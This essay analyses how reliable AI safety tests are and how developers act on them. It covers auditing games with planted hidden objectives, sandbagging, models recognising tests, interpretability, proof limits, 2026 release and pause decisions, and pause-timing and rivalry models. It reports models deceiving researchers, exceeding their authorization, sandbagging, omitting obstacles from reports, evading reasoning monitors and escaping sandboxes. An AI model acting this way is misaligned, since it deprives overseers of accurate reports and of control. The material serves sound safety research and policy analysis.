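At a loss of 100,000, if one unsafe system passed the test, the number of unsafe systems needed would rise from 830 to about 1,300. Someone with greater initial confidence, such as 0.95, would need only about 175, because they could tolerate 1.7% of unsafe systems passing. The head of safety could also combine tests. Four independent tests that each let through 20% of unsafe systems would together let through 0.16%, which is low enough even after allowing for the extra false alarms. But she would need unsafe systems to find out whether the tests err independently.

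Nobody has 830 realistic unsafe models. Developers have found faults in their own models, but only the ones some check caught, so they can't use those faults to estimate how many others got through. Training hundreds of new models as capable as the one under test would cost far too much. Small variations on one faulty model are cheap to make, but a test that catches one will probably catch the rest, so testing fifty may provide little more evidence than testing one. The most dangerous systems may also be more capable than any that exist yet.

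### Searching for a planted fault

Researchers have started to evaluate safety tests by deliberately planting faults in models, so that the right answer is known. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in its own scoring and to hide this aim. Four teams who didn't know the aim tried to discover it, and three succeeded. The fourth could only converse with the model, while the others could also study its internals and training data.

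A team can play this game only once, because it then knows the answer. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, from July 2025, describes AI auditors that can play it repeatedly. An agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools found the hidden aim in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first ideas, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. These rates may be inflated, because Anthropic had used the same game to develop the agent. Another agent held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel and found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read through the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

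In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made a larger collection of 56 models by training each of 14 behaviours into a model in four different ways. The behaviours included flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. All the models were also trained not to confess. An AI auditor investigated each model and then made ten guesses. At least one guess was right 35.5% of the time with conversation alone, and 58% of the time with the best additional tool. Averaged over the tools, the auditor succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained by the easiest method to detect and 22.2% on those trained by the hardest, where no tool improved on plain conversation by more than about two percentage points.

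Even with the best tool, the auditor missed the behaviour 42% of the time, above the lenient limit of 36%. The comparison is rough. The auditor was a small model working alone, and a company might hold back a system that looked suspicious even if nobody could name the fault. On the other hand, a real auditor doesn't know that there is a fault to find. Every model in the collection had a fault, so the experiment can't show how often the auditor would report one in a model that had none.

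*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested for both kinds of error. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test, which could lead a developer to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and a second team had 160 person-hours to identify them. The second team caught one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly accused the three models that weren't sandbagging. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly, still worse than chance. Taylor and colleagues warn that the sample is too small to estimate error rates.

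They also found that sandbagging was easier to remove than to detect. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to the kind of question it was failing restored its full ability every time. The training sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use such training in the short term to remove any possible sandbagging. If it also works on sandbagging that occurs naturally, a developer could measure what a model can do without finding out whether it had been sandbagging.

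An auditing tool's error rate may depend on how the tool is set up. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, studied Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents a scenario to draw out bad behaviour from another and other models score the result from 1 to 10. They measured how much models cheated on impossible coding tasks, and varied only what they gave the auditing model to read. Records of the tested model's past behaviour raised the average score from 1.7 to 6.1 in one pairing of auditor and model. A short summary of a related test produced most of the same increase. A real codebase, which other researchers had used to make scenarios more lifelike, lowered the score from 4.8 to 1.3 in another pairing. The reading material had no consistent effect on the scores for two other behaviours. A company that measured the tool's error rate with one set-up and then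 audited its new model with another could be relying on the wrong figure.

It isn't clear whether natural faults are easier or harder to find than planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect they are harder, because narrow extra training changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, while a natural fault may be spread more widely. Taylor and colleagues note that their models might be harder to catch than models that sandbag by accident, since one team built them to fool the other. Auditors can find some natural faults. When Anthropic's agents examined Claude 4, they found unplanted oddities, including a tendency to drift into what the company calls a "spiritual bliss" state. But nobody has a complete list of Claude 4's faults to compare these findings with.

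### When good behaviour is weak evidence

A pass raises the probability of safety only to the extent that safe systems pass more often than unsafe ones. Suppose a deceptive system can tell when it is being tested and then acts just as a safe system would. If 90% of both kinds pass, the head of safety's estimate stays at 0.80 after a pass, and it would still be 0.80 after another thousand scenarios of the same sort.

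Probably not all unsafe systems are like this, but a small minority would be enough to cause trouble. If one unsafe system in 20 would pass every behavioural test, at least 5% of unsafe systems would pass however many such tests were run. That share is well within the limit at a loss of 1,000 but about 14 times too high at a loss of 100,000.

Models recognise tests, and some do so more often than earlier models did. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the rate rose from 2% to 20.6% over one experimental training run. Developers usually measure this by having another model search the written reasoning for remarks about being tested, which misses any recognition that goes unmentioned. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute in which such remarks became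 less common while recognition became more common. Claude Opus 4.5 spontaneously mentioned being tested 11% of the time, and its successor, Opus 4.6, only 2.3%. But when asked after the interaction, Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 45.5%.

Asking a model afterwards whether it suspected a test is also imperfect, because the question may prompt a suspicion it didn't have earlier. Donnelly and colleagues therefore trained a model to add a "§" sign to its answer whenever it thought it was being tested, and not to mention this in its reasoning. The sign appeared in over 99% of answers on two sets of exam-style questions, about 15% of answers to messages that people had sent to real chatbots, and only 5% of answers to a standard set of harmful requests. This model, at least, was mainly recognising questions that look like an exam, and it suspected a test more often when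 answering real users' messages than when answering some safety tests.

Donnelly and colleagues then used the sign as an answer key and tried to predict it from the model's internal activity. They used three families of interpretability tools, including probes, which are simple statistical detectors trained on that activity. None worked reliably, even though the cues in this experiment were conspicuous.

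A model might recognise a test and still act the same way in real use, so high recognition doesn't show that a model is deceptive or unsafe. It does make the false-pass rate harder to estimate. Donnelly and colleagues review studies with conflicting results on how much recognition affects behaviour. In one study, adding or removing remarks about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. In another, doing so had little or no effect on the answers of openly available models.

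Apollo drew much the same conclusion in September 2026 about GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. Astra mentioned that it was being tested much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did. According to Transformer, Apollo wrote that the model's low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". Someone who accepts this and thought Astra was 80% likely to be safe should still think so after reading Apollo's results.

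### Amodei's brain scan and Nanda's reply

If behaviour is unreliable evidence, researchers can try to look inside the model. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that looking for deceit by interacting with a model is a bit like asking people whether they are terrorists, which is obviously unreliable even though one can learn something from how they answer. He hopes for a "brain scan" with a high probability of revealing many problems, including a tendency to lie or seek power. Developers could scan a model, adjust its training and scan it again, as a doctor might use an MRI before and after treatment.

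Recent progress encouraged Amodei. Researchers at Anthropic had found over 30 million "features" in one medium-sized model, which are patterns of internal activity that match concepts people can recognise. They had also begun to trace how one feature triggers another as a model works out an answer. In the exercise by Marks and colleagues, some of the successful teams had made good use of interpretability tools. Amodei admitted that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. Still, Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and he said he would bet strongly on a reliable scan of even very advanced AI within five to ten years. He worried that extremely powerful systems might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, before the scan was ready.

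Neel Nanda, who led an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replied in May 2025 with *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He originally set out to refute the claim that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception, which he had once believed. He later added a correction saying that Amodei hadn't explicitly made this claim, but Nanda's main argument doesn't depend on whether Amodei did.

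People trust interpretability because a clever, deceptive model's thoughts should be much harder to fake than its behaviour. Nanda thinks they hold behavioural tests to a higher standard than interpretability. Interpretability tools make errors even when a model isn't deceptive, partly because networks store many concepts in overlapping patterns that are hard to separate. A researcher who finds no mechanism for deception also can't easily rule out having missed one. Nanda concludes that neither approach is likely to become highly reliable for superintelligent systems without a breakthrough. He isn't very confident of this, because he has no idea what huge numbers of AI researchers might achieve.

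The two men are partly talking about different standards. Nanda tentatively takes "highly reliable" to mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. The head of safety, facing a loss of 100,000, would need a test nearly as strict, one that stopped 99.64% of unsafe systems. Anthropic's goal for 2027 is to detect "most" problems. A scan that caught 90% of unsafe systems would arguably meet that goal. It would be very valuable at a loss of 1,000 but wouldn't by itself justify deployment at a loss of 100,000. So Anthropic could reach its goal and Nanda could still be right. The two men disagree more directly about whether a truly reliable scan for very advanced AI is five to ten years away.

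Experiments since then have mostly supported Nanda's view of the current tools. In *AuditBench*, interpretability tools helped on one of the easier kinds of model but made the auditor slightly worse on the models trained hardest not to confess. But the AI agents that solved the game by Marks and colleagues relied on such tools, and probes did better than reading transcripts in the sandbagging game. Nanda told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes" because they are simple and they work. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from December 2025, he said his team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer models to work it could check on current ones. He values interpretability mainly as one layer among several, whose mistakes may differ from those of behavioural tests. In the calculation above, four mediocre tests were so powerful together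 because their mistakes were independent in this way.

Nanda thought a different method offered easier gains. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can have another model check it for signs of bad intent. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that this had become harder with GPT-6 Astra. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes the company as saying that the model's reasoning contains less "incriminating information about the model's misbehavior" than that of earlier models. OpenAI also wrote in its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions.

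That last finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. The company had seen no evidence that Astra hid its reasoning in ordinary, seemingly unrelated text, and in its alignment tests Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. But if Astra recognises tests as often as Apollo thinks, a good result on alignment tests can't make up for weaker monitoring. Tomek Korbak of OpenAI wrote, in a post quoted by the technology news site The Stack, that this kind of monitoring "has no good substitute now".

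### A proof that certificates are impossible

A mathematical proof could cover situations that nobody has tested, so a developer with a proof of safety wouldn't need 830 unsafe models. Agarwal (2026), in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, argues that no procedure can certify alignment in the fullest sense. The paper is a preprint by an independent researcher. It defines a full certification procedure by three properties:

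- **Soundness:** it never certifies a misaligned system.
- **Generality:** it certifies every aligned system, and the certificate covers every possible input.
- **Tractability:** its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size.

Agarwal claims that a procedure can have any two of these properties but never all three, and argues separately for each pair:

1. A sound and general procedure can't be fast. Even for simple networks and simple requirements, the number of cases to check can grow exponentially with the network's size. For models that can reason at unlimited length, no algorithm can always give an answer. This follows from Rice's theorem (1953), by which no algorithm can decide non-trivial questions about what an arbitrary program computes.
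2. A sound and fast procedure can't be general. Rearranging the units inside a network can change its internal representation while leaving all its outputs the same. Agarwal assumes that one such version can be aligned and another misaligned. A sound procedure has to treat them alike, so it will either certify a misaligned system or reject an aligned one.
3. A general and fast procedure can't be sound. It has time to examine only finitely many inputs, and two systems can agree on all of those and differ elsewhere.

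The first argument is the strongest and would rule out a full certificate on its own. However, Rice's theorem concerns a single procedure that has to work for every program. It doesn't prevent anyone from proving that one particular system is safe, especially if it was designed with a proof in mind. Real models also stop after a limited amount of text, so checking every case is possible in principle, though hopelessly slow.

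The third argument works against testing but not against all proof, because someone who reasons about how a system works doesn't have to try every input. Agarwal's own example of certainty is a sorting program, for which a finite proof covers infinitely many lists.

The second argument has a more serious problem. Its main theorem assumes both that alignment depends only on what a system computes and that two systems that compute exactly the same thing can differ in alignment. These assumptions contradict each other, so the theorem as stated applies to nothing. The first and third arguments don't need both assumptions, so this problem doesn't affect them. Agarwal supports the second assumption with experiments such as CoinRun. But an agent that pursues the coin and an agent that heads for the end of the level behave alike only while the coin is at the end, so they don't compute the same thing.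 If two systems gave the same output for every possible input, deploying one would be as safe as deploying the other.

Agarwal lists what verification can still do if a developer gives up one of the three properties. Exact methods can verify moderately sized networks against simple requirements, given enough time. A certificate can cover a limited range of inputs, provided the system's real use stays within that range. Random testing can bound how often a system fails. Agarwal recommends combining these methods and stating openly which guarantee is missing.

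If a developer draws 1,000 requests at random from real use and the model handles all of them safely, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than 0.3% of such requests. This is a bound on how often one model fails, which is easy to confuse with what the head of safety wanted to know, how often unsafe models pass. A model that did serious harm once in every million requests would pass this test 99.9% of the time, but at ten million requests a day it would do such harm about ten times a day.

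## Whether developers act on what tests show

Even if a developer knows a test's error rate exactly, the test is wasted if its result doesn't affect the developer's decision. In the earlier example, the test that 90% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones pass was worth 30.5 to the head of product, but only if he holds the system back whenever it fails. If he would do so half the time, and otherwise find a reason to release, the test is worth about 15. The head of safety holds back by default, so the test's value to her, 32, comes entirely from releasing after a pass. If she would hold back even then, the test is worth nothing to her.

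### What else moves a release decision

In his 2022 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith says that a decision to deploy an AI system depends on what the people in charge believe about its safety, what they stand to gain, such as profit or power, and whether they fear that a rival will deploy first. A test result directly changes only their beliefs about safety.

The other influences can outweigh a test result even when the developer interprets it correctly. After the system fails the better test, the head of product puts the chance that it is safe at about 0.70, well below the break-even probability of 0.91. But if the company would bear only 200 of the 1,000 loss, its own break-even probability is about 0.67, so it would release the system despite the failure. It would also release the system if it bore the whole loss but thought there was more than a 76% chance that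 a rival would otherwise deploy something equally dangerous.

A safety case can make this kind of reasoning visible, because the developer has to connect its evidence to a particular decision. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues set out a procedure in *Safety Cases* (2024). The developer names the system, the setting and the decision, and lists the outcomes it considers unacceptable. It defends its assumptions about the setting, such as who will have access. It then divides the system into subsystems and estimates the risk from each acting alone and from several acting together.

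They distinguish four arguments a developer could make about a system:

- **Inability:** it couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried.
- **Control:** it might be able to, but outside safeguards would stop it.
- **Trustworthiness:** it could, but it will behave well.
- **Deference:** credible AI advisers judge it to be safe.

They expected developers to start with the inability argument and to need the other arguments as their systems improved. That has happened for computer hacking. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), OpenAI's newest models meet the "Critical" threshold in the company's own risk framework, so the case for releasing them has to rest on safeguards or on good behaviour.

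*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) widened the use of such arguments. It holds that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop (which includes training) as well as to deploy. OpenAI has since proposed safety cases as a condition for continuing its most advanced training runs. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe the debate about safety cases for advanced AI as still at an early stage, although other safety-critical industries have long used them.

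A safety case does not bind a company that both writes it and decides whether it is good enough. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, wants national law to require any company that risks killing everyone to make a safety case at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight. He also wants it to be illegal to proceed until a neutral third party certifies that the system meets clear standards. He says this is vastly more than AI companies have to do now.

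### Decisions in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic made several decisions that show what moved them, at least by their own accounts.

| Decision | Evidence behind it | Where the evidence came from |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | The model went beyond its assigned tasks and tried to deceive researchers | Tests before release |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models (September) | A research model gained access to the internet | An incident |
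| Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 (September) | Anthropic rates the risk from misalignment as "low" | The company's own assessment |
| OpenAI resumes training (October) | Staff fix flaws that AI agents found while trying to break out | Tests of containment |
| OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter limits on hacking help (November) | The model is much better than GPT-6 Astra at exploiting software flaws | Tests of ability |

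OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a test stopping a release. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and had expected a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help. OpenAI described the problem more mildly than that title, saying the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what work it had done.

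It is hard to tell how much safety alone contributed. Customers don't want a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, so there were commercial as well as safety reasons to hold it back. OpenAI had also launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and could keep selling it. A developer's willingness to act on tests is easier to judge when its model is dangerous in a way customers would never notice and a rival is about to release a better one.

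The replacement came nearly two months later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI was competing fiercely with Anthropic for business customers, and that the release came days before Anthropic's stock market debut. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz discusses the test results in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model. GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter Sol did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning.

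OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how the model reported its work, then released GPT-6.2, which was worse than GPT-6 Astra in one aspect of such reporting. The two decisions may be consistent, because GPT-6.2 could be slightly worse than GPT-6 and still much better than the shelved model. Or the company's standard may have slipped as the delay grew. An outsider could distinguish these explanations by comparing the shelved and released models with a threshold fixed before the tests. Mowshowitz interprets even the unchanged scores as a decline, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve.

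Other results did change the product. In a test based on recent flaws in Chrome and its V8 engine, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice on the target in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Infobae reports that OpenAI responded with stricter default limits, which also made the new models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. When early tests showed that the new models were less resistant to attempts to get around their rules, OpenAI adjusted what the models would refuse. OpenAI said it was investigating why the models had omitted obstacles. A company can easily restrict access to a dangerous ability, but it has no similarly simple way to stop a model from leaving things out.

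In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. In response, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents escaped from their sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and communicated across barriers meant to isolate them. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses, cut the models off from the internet and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

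These tests checked the barriers around the models, not whether the models were aligned. OpenAI justified ending the pause with what Clymer and colleagues call a control argument. That can be a good reason to resume work inside a company even if nobody knows what a model would do outside it. It is a weaker reason to release a model that needs access to other people's systems to be useful.

OpenAI also judged its own fixes. It said the tests had not revealed a route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out routes that take more effort. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that in a pilot review earlier in the year, Redwood Research and METR, another organisation that evaluates AI systems, had found further weaknesses. One of them could have let agents hide hundreds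 of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

A company may find it easier to act after an incident, because nobody can dismiss an actual breach as an artificial test scenario. After an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI reviewed its agents' activity and, as a result, notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity. Those failures were at least small enough to recover from, which is necessary for trial and error to work.

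Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 5.5 is weaker evidence of how the company responds to tests. The model had a low risk rating, so a company that takes its assessments very seriously would have released it, but so would a company that planned to release it whatever the rating. To distinguish between these explanations, one would have to know what Anthropic would have done if the rating had been high.

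Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will manage the risks of more capable models, used to include a pledge to pause if safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. One can defend this change with Shah's argument about rivals, but it also means that the same bad test result can lead to a pause one month and not the next, depending on how competitors are doing.

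### Ending a pause

Suppose the head of safety has paused work on a system that is in fact safe. She puts the chance that it is safe at 0.80, and her threshold for release is 0.91. Unless she learns more, her estimate will stay at 0.80 and she will never have grounds to release it. Nearly all the new evidence has to come from deliberate study, because a paused system doesn't build up the record that a system in use would, however misleading that record might be.

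Most pauses would end even without evidence that the system was safe, because money would run short, a rival would catch up, or a new chief executive would lose patience. Those pressures would end a pause on an unsafe system just as readily as a pause on a safe one. A company that couldn't tell which kind it had would delay a safe system for years and then release whatever system it had, at the same risk as before.

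The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed a similar choice in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). A planner has to decide whether to develop a piece of wild land now or preserve it and keep the option of developing it later. Development can't be undone. Arrow and Fisher showed that if the planner will learn more about the value of preservation in the meantime, he should count the lost chance to use that knowledge against developing now, even if he isn't averse to risk.

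The same reasoning applies to the head of product, who puts the chance of safety at 0.95. If his only choices were to release now or never, he would release now, for an expected value of 45. But suppose a perfect check will be ready in a year, and waiting for it would reduce the benefit of a safe release from 100 to 80. Waiting then has an expected value of 0.95 × 80 = 76, which is more than the 45 from releasing now, so he should wait.

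If no check is coming, a release next year is worth only 76 − 50 = 26, and he should release today. The extra value of waiting, often called option value, comes from what he will learn and how he will use it. A pause in which nobody learns anything has no option value, though it may be worthwhile for other reasons, such as allowing time to make the system safer.

The comparison with wild land is also limited, because preserving the land keeps both choices open while pausing a release can close some off. Another developer may release a dangerous system first. If the paused system is safe and would have cured diseases, some people will die of those diseases before it arrives.

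Carlsmith argues in his 2026 essay on restraint that anyone designing a pause should plan for both "green-lighting" (letting development go ahead) and "red-lighting" (stopping it). He doubts that a complete stop could last for decades, because many actors could build dangerous AI, governments change and may withdraw from agreements, and research into better algorithms is hard to police. He cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, someone with a tenth of the leader's computing power could catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years.

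If a pause can last only a few years, its value depends largely on how people use the time. Carlsmith thinks they should use it mainly for alignment research on real AI systems, including research done by AI systems themselves. He also expects governments to be more willing to adopt restrictions that come with a serious plan for lifting them. He favours letting development continue in stages, with developers required to meet a safety standard before moving to the next stage. The standard could change if unapproved projects were evading the restrictions and catching up.

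Some advocates of a pause would lift it only after a formal proof of safety or an extremely broad consensus. Carlsmith thinks standards this high can mislead people, because another year of waiting has dangers of its own. Someone who believes that any catastrophe from AI would be far worse than those dangers may still want a very high standard, but they should at least say what evidence could meet it, because a pause with no stated condition for ending is effectively permanent.

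### How long waiting is worth it

Carlsmith uses two background risks to estimate the harm from a year's delay. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, an average individual risk of 0.75%. For civilisation as a whole, he assumes a 0.1% annual chance, or roughly 10% over a century, of an existential catastrophe from something other than AI, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic.

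The assumption least favourable to waiting is that safe superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would eliminate both risks. On that assumption, another year of delay is worth it if it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on whether one cares more about civilisation's survival or about people alive now. Carlsmith thinks safety work could easily achieve that reduction each year for some years, though perhaps not for decades.

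He acknowledges that the background risks could change during a pause. Limited AI tools might reduce them, but the spread of AI that helps people make biological weapons might raise them.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) reaches a conclusion that favors less delay, considering only the interests of people alive today. He compares them to a patient with severe heart disease, who might die in surgery but will eventually die of the disease without it. People now have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom calculates that they would have about 1,400 if superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If the only choice were between launching superintelligence now and never, launching it would increase their life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97%.

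The choice looks different if safety improves with time. Let m₀ be the annual risk of death before superintelligence, which is 1/40 here, m₁ the risk afterwards, which is 1/1,400, and p(t) the chance that a launch in year t kills everyone. A person's expected remaining years are:

> (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) · (1 − p(t)) / m₁

The first term is the time the person can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of living until the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times 1,400 years. Setting the derivative to zero shows that people should keep waiting while p falls by more than m₀(1 − p) − m₁ per year.

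Suppose the risk starts at 50% and safety work removes a tenth of what remains each year. At first the risk falls by about 5 percentage points a year, while the cost of waiting is only about 1.2 points, so waiting is clearly worthwhile. After 9.4 years, the risk is down to about 19%. It is then falling by about 2 points a year, which no longer exceeds the cost of waiting. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these delays for other cases:

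| Share of the remaining risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

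People wait longest when progress is slow or moderate. When progress is fast, they don't need to wait long, and when there is none, they gain nothing by waiting.

The optimal delay is very sensitive to the background risk. Bostrom's figure of 1/40 is 2.5% a year, over three times Carlsmith's 0.75%. Carlsmith uses the share of people who die in a typical year, while Bostrom spreads each person's future decline evenly over the years that person has left, which suits a question about the lifespans of people alive now. Using 0.75% and Carlsmith's assumption that success removes the risk entirely raises the optimal delay in the case just described from 9.4 years to about 19. Using his 0.1% for civilisation raises it to about 38. Both results assume that safety work keeps removing a tenth of the remaining risk every year, which is doubtful over such a long time.

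Bostrom's other adjustments matter less in this case. If people care 3% less about each successive year, the best delay is 11.3 years. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, the best delay falls to 6.7 years. It rises to 8.4 if people also value an extra year less the longer they already expect to live.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as mostly favouring rushing, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Carlsmith thinks that leaving out future people would be a glaring moral omission in a decision about humanity's survival. Bostrom considers only existing people and leaves the wider question for later work, so the delays in his paper address only part of the question and can't by themselves justify a launch date.

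Bostrom expects safety work to speed up once researchers have the finished system to study, and to slow down after they solve the easier problems. In many of his scenarios, it is therefore best to move quickly until the system exists and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. He also warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good.

Another version of Bostrom's model separates making a system safer from finding out how safe it is. The risk at the start of the pause may be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, and the developer considers all seven equally likely. The developer runs a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by a fifth since the last one. The chance of failing a test equals the risk at that moment, so a system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe passes four times out of five. Such tests can identify a very dangerous system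 after a few attempts, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

Even these weak tests make a large difference to a system that was fairly safe from the start. In one scenario, the remaining risk falls at an annual rate of 70% for the first few months, 25% for the next year, 10% for five years and 2% after that. Without tests, the developer can't tell the seven cases apart and waits 6.3 years in all of them. With tests, the expected delay depends on the system:

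| Risk at the start, unknown to the developer | Delay without tests | Expected delay with tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.3 years | 1.6 years |
| 20% | 6.3 years | 3.2 years |
| 50% | 6.3 years | 4.8 years |
| 99% | 6.3 years | 6.1 years |

Testing brings the launch forward by about two years on average across all seven cases. The average risk at launch rises slightly, from 15.4% to 16.9%, but in the model the time saved outweighs the extra risk. If safety work in the middle years is only half as fast, testing instead delays the average launch from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the risk from 22.9% to 20.6%. In both scenarios, testing is better than no testing, by about 3% and 3.6% on the paper's measure of value. Bostrom attributes these small gains partly to his tests being few and insensitive.

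The model assumes that the developer follows the best policy whatever the tests show. Bostrom says the value of testing depends crucially on whether decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results. In the first scenario, a developer that ran every test but kept to its original schedule would still wait 6.3 years to deploy the safest system, however many tests it passed.

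## Whether verification helps rivals to hold back together

A developer that would gladly wait for better evidence may still release its system if it expects a rival to release first. For both to wait, they need to know whether the systems are safe and, separately, whether each side is keeping its agreement to hold back. Inspectors who count the chips in a data centre can confirm that nobody is training a large model there, but they learn nothing about any model's aims. A proof that one system is safe also doesn't rule out that its owner is running another project in secret.

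A company's staff may trust their system because they watched its training and ran the tests, but a rival hears only their claim and has reason to doubt it. The company might call its system safe to get permission to go ahead, or call such systems dangerous to get competitors to slow down. Evidence about safety will therefore change what a rival does only if the rival, or somebody it trusts, can check it.

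### Checking a promise and checking a system

Carlsmith thinks governments could check each other's promises largely by watching computing power. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them, and large data centres need a lot of electricity. Secret research into algorithms is harder to detect, and he thinks the surveillance needed to rule it out would itself be frightening. He guesses that a large coalition could be reasonably confident for at least a few years that nobody was building AI that could end the world.

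Checking that a rival's next system is safe can also expose the rival's trade secrets. Within one country, a company can show its safety case, trade secrets included, to a regulator that doesn't build AI and has rules against leaks. Carlsmith doubts that this would work between the United States and China. If an international body's staff included people from China, or people secretly working for China, American officials would assume that any algorithm in the safety case had leaked. A leaked algorithm could also help secret projects catch up, which would shorten how long a pause could last.

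The leading country might have to give up its lead in algorithms to prove that its next system is safe. Carlsmith suggests that more neutral evaluators or new AI tools for verification might help, but he treats the problem as a serious obstacle. Two hostile countries may find it easier to verify that both have stopped than to verify that either can continue safely.

### A game for two developers

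People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by rushing, whatever the other does, so both rush even though both would prefer that neither did. Carlsmith thinks this description can make the situation look worse than it is. In his example, the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival country does, and 10% if neither rushes.

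To turn this into a game, suppose that extinction is worth 0 to you. A surviving world is worth 1 if you lead it, 0.5 if the rival leads it and 0.75 if you share power. (These values are illustrative and not Carlsmith's.) If both of you rush, you are equally likely to be first. Your expected results are then:

| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **You hold back** | 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 |
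| **You rush** | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.35 |

Your best choice is to hold back if the rival holds back and to rush if it rushes. Suppose the rival sees the game the same way with the roles swapped, so that each side believes it is the safer builder, though they can't both be right. Then holding back together and rushing together are both stable, because in either case neither side gains by changing course alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but who will each go after a hare if they expect the others to leave.

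Your best choice therefore depends on what you expect the rival to do. With these figures, holding back is better if you think the rival is more than about 46% likely to do the same. If inspectors raised your estimate from 30% to 70%, your best choice would change from rushing to holding back, even though nobody had learned anything new about the safety of either system. Carlsmith warns that expectations can also be self-fulfilling, since a country that announces its rival will obviously rush gives the rival a reason to do so.

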